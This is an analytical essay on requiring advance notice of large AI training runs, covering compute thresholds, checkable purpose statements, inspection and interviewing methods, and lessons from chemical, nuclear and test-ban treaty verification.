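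Pre-training has since become important again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's scores have improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says such scores can help forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but warns that they do not reflect reinforcement learning. A notice therefore has to cover both pre-training and reinforcement learning if the recipient is to know how strong the finished model will be.

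Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and then adds 2 × 10^24 a week through reinforcement learning. This takes up about 8% of a cluster of 10^20 operations a second, so the company could easily run it alongside other work. After ten weeks, the model's total reaches 10^26, although nobody decided on any particular day to start a large run. The BIS proposal did not say whether the company had to add the stages together. The Commission does add them, but its only compute threshold is 10^25, which the model passed during pre-training, so growth after that would not by itself require another notice.

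A drafter could avoid the problem by tying notices to the model's total compute. The developer would report before the total passed 3 × 10^25, 10^26, 3 × 10^26 and so on, whatever kind of training it was doing. In this example, the developer could predict ten weeks ahead when the total would pass the mark. It would have to keep a running total for each model, which the Commission's guidelines already call for from developers approaching the EU threshold.

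### Large developers, smaller runs

A rule requiring early notice does not help with runs that fall below its threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic said that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The statement appears in a Chinese news-agency report, 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026). If the statement is accurate, a duty to announce runs above 10^26 operations would have missed most of the models that a leading developer released in 2026.

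Anthropic had earlier said something similar about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025. According to a note on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company said that it was not a 10^26 model, though future ones would be much bigger. Neither statement comes with an independent check, and the compute total can depend on what a company counts. For example, the Commission includes the compute used to generate most synthetic training data, which a company might leave out.

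Outsiders' estimates are not accurate enough to settle the matter. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used the formula above to estimate the size of Anthropic's Mythos model. Assuming 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their 8-bit speed, the commenter calculated about 1.3 × 10^27 operations and considered roughly 10^27 a reasonable guess. That is more than ten times the threshold, but it does not contradict Anthropic's statement, which covered most of its models, not all. The cluster and the duration are guesses, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

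More efficient methods will probably make the problem worse. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) claims that the start-up matched a leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about 50 times less compute. Magic then trained a model with ten times more compute than in that first run, on the order of 10^24 operations, and said it outperformed every publicly available open base model at predicting text. These are the company's own measurements, and they cover only base models, before any reinforcement learning. A run of that size would be well below the EU threshold and far below the American ones.

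Lowering the threshold would catch more of these runs, but it would also make it harder to get notice in time. A run of 10^24 operations takes about seven hours on a cluster of 10^20 operations a second, and about 38 minutes on the whole of Colossus 2. For runs this short, notice due days after the start is no better than a report after completion, so a rule with a lower threshold would depend more on notice before the run starts.

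### Rolling notices

Under a rolling system, a company might give a first notice when it books the chips, with an approximate start date and amount of compute, then confirm or correct those details shortly before training begins. If it sent the first notice ten weeks ahead, the authority would have time for questions and most of the security work described above.

More frequent filing on fixed dates would help less. With monthly notices, a company using the cluster of 10^20 operations a second could fit only about 10^26 operations between deadlines, which would nearly close the gap for a threshold of that size. On the whole of Colossus 2, it could still fit ten runs of that size into a month. Requiring notice a set period before each run works on a cluster of any speed, provided that the company may not start until the period has passed. The authority would not have to approve the run, but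 the company could no longer start on the day it files.

Ten weeks is a long time for a developer with a promising idea to wait for a run that takes 2.7 days, especially since researchers often decide on an experiment after seeing the result of the previous one. A company might respond by giving notice of every run it could conceivably want and cancelling most of them later. The authority would then struggle to pick out the few runs that mattered from a register full of runs that never happened. A drafter could discourage this by requiring each notice to name the cluster and by letting notices lapse if training did not begin within, say, 60 days of the declared date. A developer that postponed a run for safety reasons could renew its notice with a short amendment, though one that had only reserved a place would have to keep renewing notices for runs it did not intend to carry out.

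## What is a purpose stated before training worth as evidence?

Even a notice filed ten weeks early gives inspectors no useful evidence if its wording would fit almost any training run. Suppose the developer in the example of the unexplained month had announced beforehand that it would use its 10,000 chips "to train a general-purpose model". That would be true of a customer-service chatbot, a model built to find flaws in other people's software, or an experimental model that the company meant to keep in-house. It would be false only if the chips did something quite different, such as simulating the climate. Inspectors who later found signs of training would have confirmed the statement without learning anything more about the purpose.

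A purpose statement is useful as evidence only if inspectors could find something that contradicts it. The more findings it rules out, the more inspectors learn when they find none of them.

### What a notice could contain

The table lists eight things a notice could state, ordered roughly from hardest to easiest to check. The examples are invented and describe a run lasting all of September on 10,000 H100s.

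| Entry | Vague version | Checkable version | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "Commercial products" | "A coding assistant for businesses; no use in our own AI research before December" | Internal messages, staff interviews, logs of who used the model |
| Model type | "A foundation model" | "A text model with 200 billion parameters" | The saved weights |
| Kinds of data | "Public and licensed data" | "10 trillion tokens of web text and code, no genetic sequences" | The stored training data |
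| Training method | "Standard methods" | "Pre-training only, starting from random weights" | The training code and saved copies of the unfinished model |
| Compute | "Above the threshold" | "1.2 × 10^25 operations, within 10%" | Chip-hours and power draw |
| Site | "Our data centres" | "10,000 H100s in one named building" | A visit, delivery and maintenance records |
| Dates | "This autumn" | "1 to 30 September" | Power and network logs |
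| Planned tests | "Appropriate safety testing" | "A cyberattack test on 15 September and another before anyone uses the model" | Dated test results, or their absence |

Intended use is hard to check because a power log doesn't show what a developer plans to do with a model. Plans can also change honestly. A company might intend to sell a coding assistant and later find that customers want the model for chemistry. Scher and Thiergart expect staff interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, and there may be few other ways to check intended use. A drafter can make it easier to check by asking developers which uses they rule out, and for how long. If a company promises not to use the model in its own research before December, an access log from November could show that it broke the promise.

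*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes three kinds of claim that future chips might certify: the amount of computing in a training run, the type of work (such as AI or non-AI, pre-training or later enhancement), and details of the model or its data, such as whether the training data include high-risk content. None of these claims covers what the company intends to do with the model.

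Inspectors can also check some entries against each other, so a developer who falsifies one number has to falsify several. The European Commission's formula gives about 1.2 × 10^25 operations for the parameters and tokens in the table, close to the 1.3 × 10^25 that the chips could perform in September. If the developer had declared only 50 billion parameters and the same data, the formula would give 3 × 10^24 operations, and the inspectors could ask what the chips did with the other 10^25.

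For more detailed claims, a verifier can re-run part of the declared work, as in the chip-hour accounting described earlier. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the developer declares its training code, its data and the copies of the model saved during training, and the verifier picks the parts to re-run at random. Random selection reduces the amount of work the verifier has to re-run. If a developer had falsified 5% of the segments and the verifier re-ran 50 of them, the verifier would have a 92% chance of including at least one false segment. The verifier must also apply constraints that rule out forgeries, because a dishonest developer might construct a false training history whose results can be reproduced.

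A verifier can check a declaration written after the run against the developer's files, provided that the developer kept them. An advance statement adds little when the records are complete enough for this check, or when inspectors have no records to compare it with. It helps most when partial records are consistent with several explanations and the developer could otherwise choose one after the run.

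Measurements from outside the chips are evidence of this in-between kind. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a monitor that measures the electric current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training. The monitor compares the current with recordings of declared work and scores how well they match. Hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The score could show that a chip was not doing the declared work, but not what it was doing instead.

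A verifier also has to make the reference recordings when the operator cannot secretly train, because otherwise the operator could include forbidden work in them. The researchers used their own honest runs, an advantage a real verifier would not have. A verifier can't supervise a recording of work it hasn't been told about, which is a practical reason to require details early. The paper also cites two studies by Kimpson and colleagues that show how declarations help. In one, an estimate of hidden computing based on power draw became much tighter once the verifier could re-run the declared work. In the other, a monitor calibrated on declared work detected hidden training in simulated data-centre power readings.

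Research on lying gives a modest further reason to insist on checkable detail. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) discusses a meta-analysis, which pooled 28 comparisons between liars and truth-tellers from earlier studies. Truth-tellers gave more verifiable details, by about half a standard deviation, but liars did not give more unverifiable ones. Most of the studies were small, and many of those with the largest effects were co-authored by the researchers who first proposed the idea.

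An honest company also has a reason to be vague that an honest suspect usually lacks, because it needs to protect trade secrets in its data and methods. Inspectors should therefore not infer much from a vague notice if the rule allowed one. Drafters can avoid the problem by listing what a notice must include, and might let developers seal the most sensitive entries.

### An illustration with numbers

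Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 cases of heavy chip use, 100 of which are violations. In each case the developer gives an account of what the chips did, and the inspectors check it against the records. An account survives if they find no contradiction. The numbers here are invented, only to show how timing changes the result.

Honest accounts survive with probability 0.95, because records are sometimes wrong or incomplete. A single false story survives with probability 0.2. If every developer must fix its account before the run, 855 of the 900 honest accounts survive and so do 20 of the 100 false ones. A surviving account then leaves a 2.3% chance of a violation:

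20 / (20 + 855) = 0.023

Now suppose that developers explain themselves afterwards and already know what the inspectors observed. A violator with five independent stories can compare each one with the observations and use any that fits. The chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or 0.33, so the violator succeeds with probability 0.67. About 67 false accounts survive instead of 20, and the chance of a violation behind a surviving account rises to 7.3%:

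67 / (67 + 855) = 0.073

An explanation given afterwards is still some evidence of innocence, since it lowers the inspectors' estimate of the chance of a violation from 10% to 7.3%. It is weaker evidence than a purpose stated in advance because the violator had more ways to pass. Early filing therefore helps only if the notice commits the developer to something. A developer that listed five different purposes in its notice would gain the same advantage as one that explained afterwards, because it could later point to whichever purpose fitted.

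The figure of 0.67 assumes the stories are independent. If one network log would refute all five, they are no better than one. But if the violator designed each story to fit a different set of findings, five stories could fit every possible finding. The 0.2 for a story fixed in advance is also uncertain, because a violator that has announced a climate simulation can run a real one on some of its chips. A developer that explains itself later can no longer change what the chips did. Advance notice therefore gives a violator time to prepare a cover, although the chips it uses for the cover are unavailable for the forbidden work.

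### When honest plans change

So far the example has assumed that honest developers are equally accurate before and after the run. In practice they postpone runs, change the data or stop early, so an honest plan will match the record less often than an honest explanation written afterwards. Suppose honest plans match only 70% of the time. Then 270 of the 900 honest developers have a mismatch, along with 80 of the 100 violators, so only 23% of mismatches come from violators.

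| | Fixed beforehand, honest plans match 95% | Chosen afterwards, knowing the evidence | Fixed beforehand, honest plans match 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest accounts that survive, of 900 | 855 | 855 | 630 |
| False accounts that survive, of 100 | 20 | 67 | 20 |
| Chance of a violation if the account survives | 2.3% | 7.3% | 3.1% |
| Chance of a violation if the account fails | 64% | 42% | 23% |

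The last column shows the drawback of advance notice when plans are unreliable. Inspectors would still catch 80 violators in a contradiction, compared with 33 under later explanation, but they would also have to question 270 honest developers instead of 45. An advance account that holds up is still more reassuring than a later one that does, but a contradicted advance account is weaker evidence of a violation than a contradicted later one.

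Allowing amendments can remove much of this problem. If honest developers report changes as they make them, and their plans then match the record 90% of the time, 90 honest developers and 80 violators will have a mismatch. The chance that a developer with a mismatch is a violator doubles to 47%. Violators gain nothing from amending as long as they have to do it without knowing what the inspectors will find. They can replace one false story with another, but the new one also has only a 20% chance of matching the record.

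That advantage disappears if the inspecting body accepts an amendment after the developer has learned of its findings. A violator can then pick its best story, just as it could if it only had to explain its compute use afterward. An amendment should count only if it arrives before the changed work begins or, for sudden changes, within a day or two and before any inspection. The inspecting body should also keep every earlier version, as clinical trial registries do. Inspectors need those versions to ask why a developer has twice changed its declared purpose just before an inspection, though the reason may be innocent.

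Drafters could instead let developers declare wide ranges, for example "between 8 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations, starting in September or October". Honest plans would match more often, but so would false ones. If ranges raised the match rate to 90% for honest plans and 30% for false ones, 44% of mismatches would be violations, and an account that survived the check would still have a 3.6% chance of hiding one. Amendments do slightly better on both measures, with 2.4% for the second, but they require more filing. A drafter might reasonably combine a narrow range for compute with a wider one for dates.

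Some mismatches between the declaration and the run have little to do with its purpose. If a run starts three weeks late but uses the declared chips and data, inspectors have almost no reason to doubt what it was for. They would have good reason to doubt it if the run used undeclared biological data, even if every date was right.

### Asking before revealing the evidence

Supporters of later explanation have a good answer to the numbers above. A violator reaches 0.67 only because it knows what the inspectors observed, and the inspectors can withhold those observations. They can ask what the chips were doing in September, record the answer, and only then show the logs. A violator that must answer without knowing the evidence has one try and returns to about 0.2, even though nobody filed a notice.

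Police interviewers use this approach, which psychologists call the Strategic Use of Evidence. The interviewer first lets the suspect describe events freely, then asks specific questions about what the evidence covers, and reveals the evidence last. If a camera filmed the suspect's car near the scene, for example, the interviewer asks whether the suspect owns a car and where it was that day, without mentioning the camera. An innocent person will usually mention the trip, while a guilty one may leave it out or deny it.

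Hartwig, Granhag, Strömwall and colleagues tested the method with 82 Swedish police trainees in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006). Half were trained in it for about three hours, and the other half interviewed as they saw fit. Each trainee read a short case file and interviewed one mock suspect, who had either committed a staged crime or done something harmless. Trained interviewers correctly judged whether the suspect was lying in 85.4% of cases, compared with 56.1% for untrained interviewers. The trained group believed only 14% of the liars they interviewed, compared with 45% for the untrained group, and believed more of the truth-tellers.

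About half of those suspects were guilty, which makes a judgement of guilt more reliable than it would be in ordinary inspections. The trained interviewers' accuracy was exceptional for this field, but if they had the same success where only 10% of cases were violations, only 39% of the people they disbelieved would be guilty.

An earlier experiment by the same group made a much simpler comparison, between disclosing evidence early and disclosing it late. Sixty-four students either stole money from a briefcase in a shop or had an innocent reason to touch it. Interviewers disclosed the witness statements and fingerprints to some at the start of the interview and to others at the end, and 128 other students judged the recordings. Observers were right 42% of the time after early disclosure and 61% after late disclosure. When suspects heard the evidence first, liars fitted it into their stories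 and mentioned it as often as truth-tellers did. A violator in the numerical example gets the same advantage from knowing what the inspectors observed. But even with late disclosure, observers recognised only 54% of the true statements, so withholding evidence did more to expose liars than to clear the innocent.

American results were weaker. A study of 59 law-enforcement officers by Luke and colleagues found 65% accuracy with training and 43% without, still a gain of 22 percentage points. According to Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Interrogation*, Luke's team gave as a possible reason that many of the Americans were experienced professionals who may already have developed their own ways of interviewing, and so may have been harder to teach than trainees. That is plausible, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

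Later reviews support the main effect but are less certain of its size. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz and Watson, 2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually than when they disclosed it early. Brennen and Magnussen list an effect of 1.72 standard deviations from that analysis, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.25, and one of 1.06 from an analysis published in 2014. Both are large for psychology, but Oleszkiewicz and Watson found signs that small studies had inflated some of the effects and advised considerable caution about their size.

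Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength*, repeated the test by videoconference with 101 participants, all playing a suspect guilty of theft. Late disclosure again produced more contradictions, both with the evidence and within the suspects' own statements, but it did not lead them to provide more new information. An inspecting body might likewise catch an operator in a false statement about September without learning what the computing was for. Because nobody in this experiment played an innocent suspect, it gives no estimate of how often honest people would contradict the evidence. Brennen and Magnussen note that innocent participants in other studies also contradicted the evidence, and conclude that a contradiction calls for further investigation rather than an immediate finding of guilt.

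The method doesn't always work. In *What to reveal and what to conceal*, researchers expected that withholding evidence about the steps leading up to a staged crime, rather than disclosing it, would produce more contradictions about the crime itself, but it did not. Guilty suspects talked about the preliminary steps and kept quiet about the crime whether or not the evidence was disclosed. An operator might similarly be frank about its electricity contract and chip purchases but vague about the training run, whatever inspectors had revealed about the contract and purchases.

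A developer may also know the method. *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015) reports an experiment in which some guilty suspects learned beforehand what tactics to expect. They became slightly more forthcoming, but remained less so than innocent suspects. A company could probably adapt better than a volunteer who had just learned about the tactics, because it may have lawyers, a month to draft a written answer, and a record of every earlier question the inspecting body has asked.

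A company may also know what evidence the inspectors hold, since a data-centre operator will usually know which meters they installed and which logs it handed over. Withholding evidence will work better when it comes from a source the operator has not thought of, such as a power company, a customer or an employee, and in separate interviews with engineers rather than a letter to the legal department. If the inspecting body keeps violators ignorant of the evidence half the time, their average chance of success in the example falls to 0.44, and the chance of a violation when an explanation survives is 4.9%. That is about halfway between the results for the two kinds of account.

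The law may limit how much an authority can hide. *Strategic Disclosure of Evidence* points out that EU law requires police to tell suspects the accusation on which they are being detained. That rule protects people in criminal proceedings, and knowing the accusation is different from knowing all the evidence. Under the EU's AI rules, the Commission must state the purpose of each request for information, which gives the recipient some idea of what prompted it. Any fair procedure will also require the authority to disclose its evidence before imposing a penalty, so the authority can only delay disclosure.

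The inspectors' evidence must also be correct. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* argues that this is an unstated assumption in models of strategic disclosure. If a faulty meter attributes one customer's power draw to another, an honest operator will contradict the evidence and appear to be lying. Inspectors who reveal the reading early give the operator a chance to point out the fault. If they wait, they should at least check the meter before drawing any conclusion.

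Inspectors can combine advance notice with withholding the logs. Even with a notice on file, they can ask the developer for a fresh account of September before revealing the logs. They can then compare the two statements with the evidence and with each other, knowing that the developer wrote the first before any of the evidence existed.

### Who has to prove what

If a rule requires notice of every training run above a threshold, an unannounced run is itself a breach, and inspectors can prove it without showing what the model was for. The rule can also require a developer that claims an exemption, for instance because it was only testing an existing model, to produce records that support the claim. Otherwise, inspectors may have to prove both that the chips were training a model and that the exemption does not apply.

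A developer training a forbidden model may prefer to file no notice, because inspectors could catch a false notice by checking it against the records but can punish a missing one only if they discover the run. The penalty for filing nothing therefore has to be at least as severe as the penalty for a false notice.

Even so, a missing notice does not prove that the purpose was forbidden. Honest developers can underestimate their compute, overlook a second training stage or misread the definition of a training run. States can agree to presume a forbidden purpose, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The presumption gives inspectors no new information, and under that treaty the accused state bears the consequences if the presumption is wrong.

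If a developer has to explain its compute use only afterward, inspectors first need some reason to ask. A failed explanation should then count against the developer only if it could have given a better one. That means the rule required it to keep the relevant records, the inspectors asked a specific question, and it had time to answer. If it deleted logs that it was required to keep, a court could reasonably infer that the logs would have hurt its case. If it deleted them lawfully, or if only a customer knows what the chips were doing, the inspectors learn little from its failure to explain and should question the customer.

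A false explanation is more serious than a missing one, and most rules would make it a breach in itself. Inspectors who proved the lie could punish it, but they would still have to show that the model was forbidden, because a company might conceal a training run for other reasons. It might be hiding a product from competitors, a theft from investors or a customer from the tax authorities.

In the example, a court that asks whether a violation is more likely than not could find against a developer after a mismatch if honest plans are reliable, since the probability of a violation is then 64%. It could not do so after a failed explanation (42%), or after a mismatch if plans often change (23%). None of these probabilities would support a criminal conviction for forbidden training. But even 23% is more than twice the rate the inspectors started with, which is reason enough to demand records and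 interview staff.

To prove the purpose itself, inspectors need evidence that a permitted run would be unlikely to produce, such as training data on a prohibited subject, dangerous abilities that the developer deliberately trained into the finished model, or an engineer's account of what the managers wanted. Suppose an engineer's account is five times as likely if there was a violation as if there was not, and does not rest on the same logs as the mismatch. If honest plans are reliable, the account would raise the probability of a violation from 64% with the mismatch alone to 90%. If honest developers often fail to keep their notices up to date, it would raise the probability only from 23% to 60%.

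## How do arms control treaties combine advance notice with later clarification?

Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has required member states to declare what their chemical plants plan to make and, later, what the plants made. If another state doubts a declaration, it can demand an explanation, which is due within ten days. Nuclear safeguards depend more on early notice of new plants. Under the treaty banning nuclear tests, notice of large chemical explosions is voluntary, and states would rely mainly on sensors and quick answers to their questions.

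### Chemical plants

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* bans chemical weapons but lets industry make chemicals that could be used in them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which publishes the treaty text, checks that states comply. The treaty groups the relevant chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers the most dangerous, such as nerve agents, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with wider industrial uses. The treaty's Verification Annex sets the deadlines for declarations, with plans for Schedule 1 chemicals due earliest.

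| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Almost any; laboratories making under 100 grams are exempt | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |
| Plan for the coming year | 90 days before the year begins | 60 days before | 60 days before | None |
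| Late addition to the plan | No short-notice rule; changes to the facility need 180 days' notice | Five days before the activity begins | Five days before | None |
| Record of the past year | Within 90 days of the year's end | Within 90 days | Within 90 days | Within about 90 days |
| Purpose | In plan and record | In plan and record | In plan and record | Main activities of the site only |

Suppose a company plans to make 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical during 2027 for use in flame retardants. Its government must declare the plan to the OPCW by 2 November 2026, including the amount, production periods and purpose. If the company wins an order in March for a second listed chemical, the government must declare that work at least five days before it begins. By 30 March 2028, the government must declare what the plant made in 2027 and for what purpose.

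The stated purpose must be fairly specific. For processing on site, the government must name the types of product. For domestic sales, it must say whether the buyer is another manufacturer or a trader and, if possible, name the final product types. For exports, it must name the countries. Inspectors can check these answers against invoices and deliveries, which they could not do with a statement that the chemical was "for industrial use".

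Companies supply the information to their own governments. According to the UK government's industry guidance, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), every British site that will exceed a Schedule 2 threshold in the coming year must file an electronic declaration. A site that exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years must also appear in its country's declarations, even if it plans no such activity for the coming year. BIS's proposed quarterly affirmations for AI companies would have worked in much the same way.

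When inspectors visit the flame-retardant plant, they can compare the plan, the later record and the plant itself. If the plant made 19 tonnes, they can ask why no late addition covered the seven tonnes above the plan. They can examine production records to check that output matched the declarations and that nobody diverted the chemical, and they take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. A visit requires at least 48 hours' notice and may last up to 96 hours. The annex sets no limit on how far a Schedule 2 plant's output may fall below its plan, so a cancelled order should not cause an honest company trouble.

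The OPCW routinely inspects only larger producers. According to UK government guidance on past activities (2025), plants must declare Schedule 2 chemicals at a tenth of the amount that allows the OPCW to inspect. The example plant qualifies for inspection because it makes more than ten tonnes. A plant making five tonnes would file the same declarations, but inspectors would not routinely visit it.

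For Schedule 1, states must give much earlier notice and accept stricter limits. A state may make these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may hold no more than a tonne in total. It must describe a new production facility at least 180 days before operations begin, and agree detailed inspection procedures with the OPCW before using it. At the main facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, a limit inspectors can check before the first batch.

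At other Schedule 1 facilities, inspectors must verify that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". If a government says it makes a nerve agent to test gas masks, and the tests need 50 grams a year, inspectors could see that a stock of eight kilograms contradicts the stated purpose without knowing what any official intended.

At the other extreme, states report ordinary organic chemicals only after production, and in broad ranges of tonnage. Drafters presumably thought that plans from every large chemical works would not justify the effort of collecting them. They required advance consent only in rare cases, such as converting a former weapons factory to civilian use. The state and the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, must agree on the plans at least 60 days before the work starts. If they cannot agree on how to verify the work, inspectors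 monitor it continuously, so the dispute need not stop it. After the conversion, inspectors have unimpeded access to the factory for ten years.

### Asking for an explanation

*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out the convention's procedure for handling doubts. A state can question another directly, and the other must reply within ten days with enough information to answer the concern and an explanation of how the information answers it. The first state can also go through the Executive Council, which has 24 hours to forward the question and another 24 to pass back the answer, so this route takes up to 12 days.

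A state that finds the answer inadequate can ask for more, and the council may have experts examine the data. If the doubt remains 60 days after the request to the council, the state can seek a special session of all the treaty's members. It can also skip these steps and request a challenge inspection of any site. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

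Quiet questions about declarations have worked better than formal accusations. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) describes how, during the convention's first six years, the United Kingdom privately asked several states about omissions and anomalies in their declarations without formally invoking Article IX. Some states corrected their declarations, and some invited British officials to visit the site. In other cases, the United Kingdom accepted that it could not get complete assurance because accurate information about past activities was no longer available. Inspectors would have the same problem if an AI developer had deleted its training logs.

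Formal requests for clarification have had poor results. After the OPCW confirmed that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent in 2020, 45 states asked Russia what it was doing about the case. Russia questioned whether the poisoning had involved Novichok and sent its own questions. In October 2023, Germany and six other states asked whether Russia had used riot control agents in combat in Ukraine. Russia denied it and demanded clarifications from Germany. Chalmers and Wingo found that neither matter had been resolved by May 2024.

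Those accusations concerned the use of weapons, not a factory's declared output, so nobody could check a production plan against a record. The replies also came from a government that denied everything and had little reason to help. A deadline can make such a government reply, but it can't ensure that the reply is useful.

### Nuclear plants and the date of the duty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. It needs the design of each new plant to plan its inspections. Iran's safeguards agreement requires Iran to provide that information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters the plant. Code 3.1 of a separate document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, sets the exact timing.

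The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) says that the older version of Code 3.1 required a state to submit a plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992, the IAEA's Board of Governors changed the standard wording so that the duty arises as soon as the state decides to build the plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first. Iran accepted the new version on 26 February 2003, but told the agency on 29 March 2007 that it would go back to the old one.

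On 21 September 2009, Iran informed the IAEA that it was building a second uranium enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), Iran said construction had begun in the second half of 2007 and that it planned to start operating the plant in 2011. Inspectors who visited in late October found the plant at an advanced stage of construction. It was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, but none had been installed. Iran said it had brought no nuclear material into the plant.

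Under the newer rule, Iran should have reported the plant by the end of 2007 at the latest, so its letter was more than 20 months late. Under the older rule, if the first nuclear material was due in January 2011, the deadline would have been July 2010, and the letter was more than nine months early.

The IAEA held that neither party could suspend the arrangements alone, so the newer rule still bound Iran and its silence until September 2009 was inconsistent with its obligations. The nuclear policy analyst Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, also concluded that Iran had broken the newer rule. Iran maintained that the rule no longer bound it and that it did not yet have to report an unfinished plant with no nuclear material. It presented its letter as cooperation rather than a legal duty.

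The agency has the better argument on suspension, because a duty to give early notice means little if a state can cancel it before starting to build. But the breach appears to have been of the Subsidiary Arrangements rather than the safeguards agreement itself. In March 2009, before Iran disclosed Fordow, the IAEA legal adviser considered the same question for two other Iranian projects. The adviser thought it difficult to conclude that following the old 180-day rule in itself breached the safeguards agreement, because the agency had accepted that rule as satisfying such agreements for some 22 years. In its November report on Fordow, the agency likewise found Iran's conduct inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements.

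Even on Iran's view of the law, it would have had to report the plant to the IAEA if it had decided to build it in 2006, before its letter suspending the newer rule. Iran said it made the decision a few months after the letter. The agency had satellite images showing construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments claimed that design work on the plant had started in 2006. But Iran said it had first prepared the site as one of several refuges from military attack and assigned it to enrichment only later. The IAEA could not disprove this from the images, so it asked to interview the project manager and designers and to see the original drawings.

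Inspectors can usually date the start of work or the arrival of material more easily than a decision. The European Commission could face this problem under the AI Act, since a developer's two weeks to give notice may start when it first knows how large a run will be. However, a notice tied to a decision arrives earlier, and records of contracts and budgets may show the date of the decision.

When Iran went back to the old rule, it argued that inspectors had no reason to verify the design of its Arak reactor, which was still under construction. The IAEA legal adviser replied that Code 3.1 governs when a state submits a design, while another article of the safeguards agreement gives inspectors a continuing right to check it. A rule for AI should likewise keep the right to inspect separate from the deadline for notice. Otherwise, a developer that disputes the deadline can also dispute the inspection.

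In 2010, the Security Council required Iran to apply the newer version of Code 3.1 (UN Security Council, 2011). That gave the duty a second legal basis, but only after the dispute over Fordow had begun.

### Nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its annex ratify it, and some have not. The organisation preparing for the treaty, the CTBTO, already operates a worldwide network that monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles.

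Chalmers and Wingo point out that the treaty requires no routine declarations, but its protocol provides for voluntary notice, in advance if possible, of any single chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more. A blast that large, such as one in a mine, can look like a nuclear test on a seismograph. If the host government has announced the time and place, analysts in other countries can match the tremor to the notice. A government that gives no notice has not broken the treaty, but other governments may ask it for an explanation.

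According to the treaty text published by the CTBTO (2022), a state that receives such a question directly has 48 hours to answer. If the question goes through the treaty's Executive Council, the council has 24 hours to forward it and another 24 to pass the answer back, so the exchange takes up to four days.

A state can also request an on-site inspection without waiting for an answer. The director-general must then immediately ask the suspected state for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The council must decide within 96 hours of the request, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote for the inspection. If they do, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is much harder to block because it goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

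The short deadlines reflect a dispute during the negotiations. Some states, including Israel, India and Pakistan, wanted to require clarification before the council considered an inspection. Others feared that questions would waste time while the traces of a test faded. Under the final text, states "should, whenever possible" try clarification first, and a state that requests an inspection must either report what it learned or explain why it did not seek clarification. Officials began drafting guidelines for the procedure in 2002 but set them aside a year later. Because the treaty is not in force, no state has yet had to answer within the 48-hour deadline.

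### How computing differs

Nuclear plants take much longer to build than models take to train. Iran expected at least three years to pass between starting work at Fordow and operating it. Although its notice was more than 20 months late under the newer rule, inspectors still arrived before the site had any centrifuges. By the earlier estimate, an AI developer using all of Colossus 2 would need only 2.7 days to reach 10^26 operations. If inspectors asked about the run when it started, a reply 48 hours later would leave them about 17 hours to act before it reached that total. With a ten-day deadline, the reply could come a week after the run had passed 10^26 operations.

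The rules for plants therefore suit data centres better than training runs. An AI agreement could require a state to report a large data centre once someone decides to build it, as in the newer version of Code 3.1, and to describe its chips before it opens. The state could then declare expected training runs each year and add new ones at least five days before they start, as states do for Schedule 2 chemicals. Five days would give inspectors time to look up the site and the developer's past declarations, but not to complete the security work discussed earlier.

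Nuclear inspectors can also weigh and sample nuclear material. At Iran's main enrichment plant, Natanz, the IAEA confirmed that operators had fed in 10,412 kilograms of uranium gas over about a year. The operators had taken out 814 kilograms of enriched product and 9,080 kilograms of other material. The remaining 518 kilograms had mostly collected in the plant's cold traps, consistent with the declared design. Dust samples contained uranium enriched to at most 4.4%, below the declared maximum of 5%.

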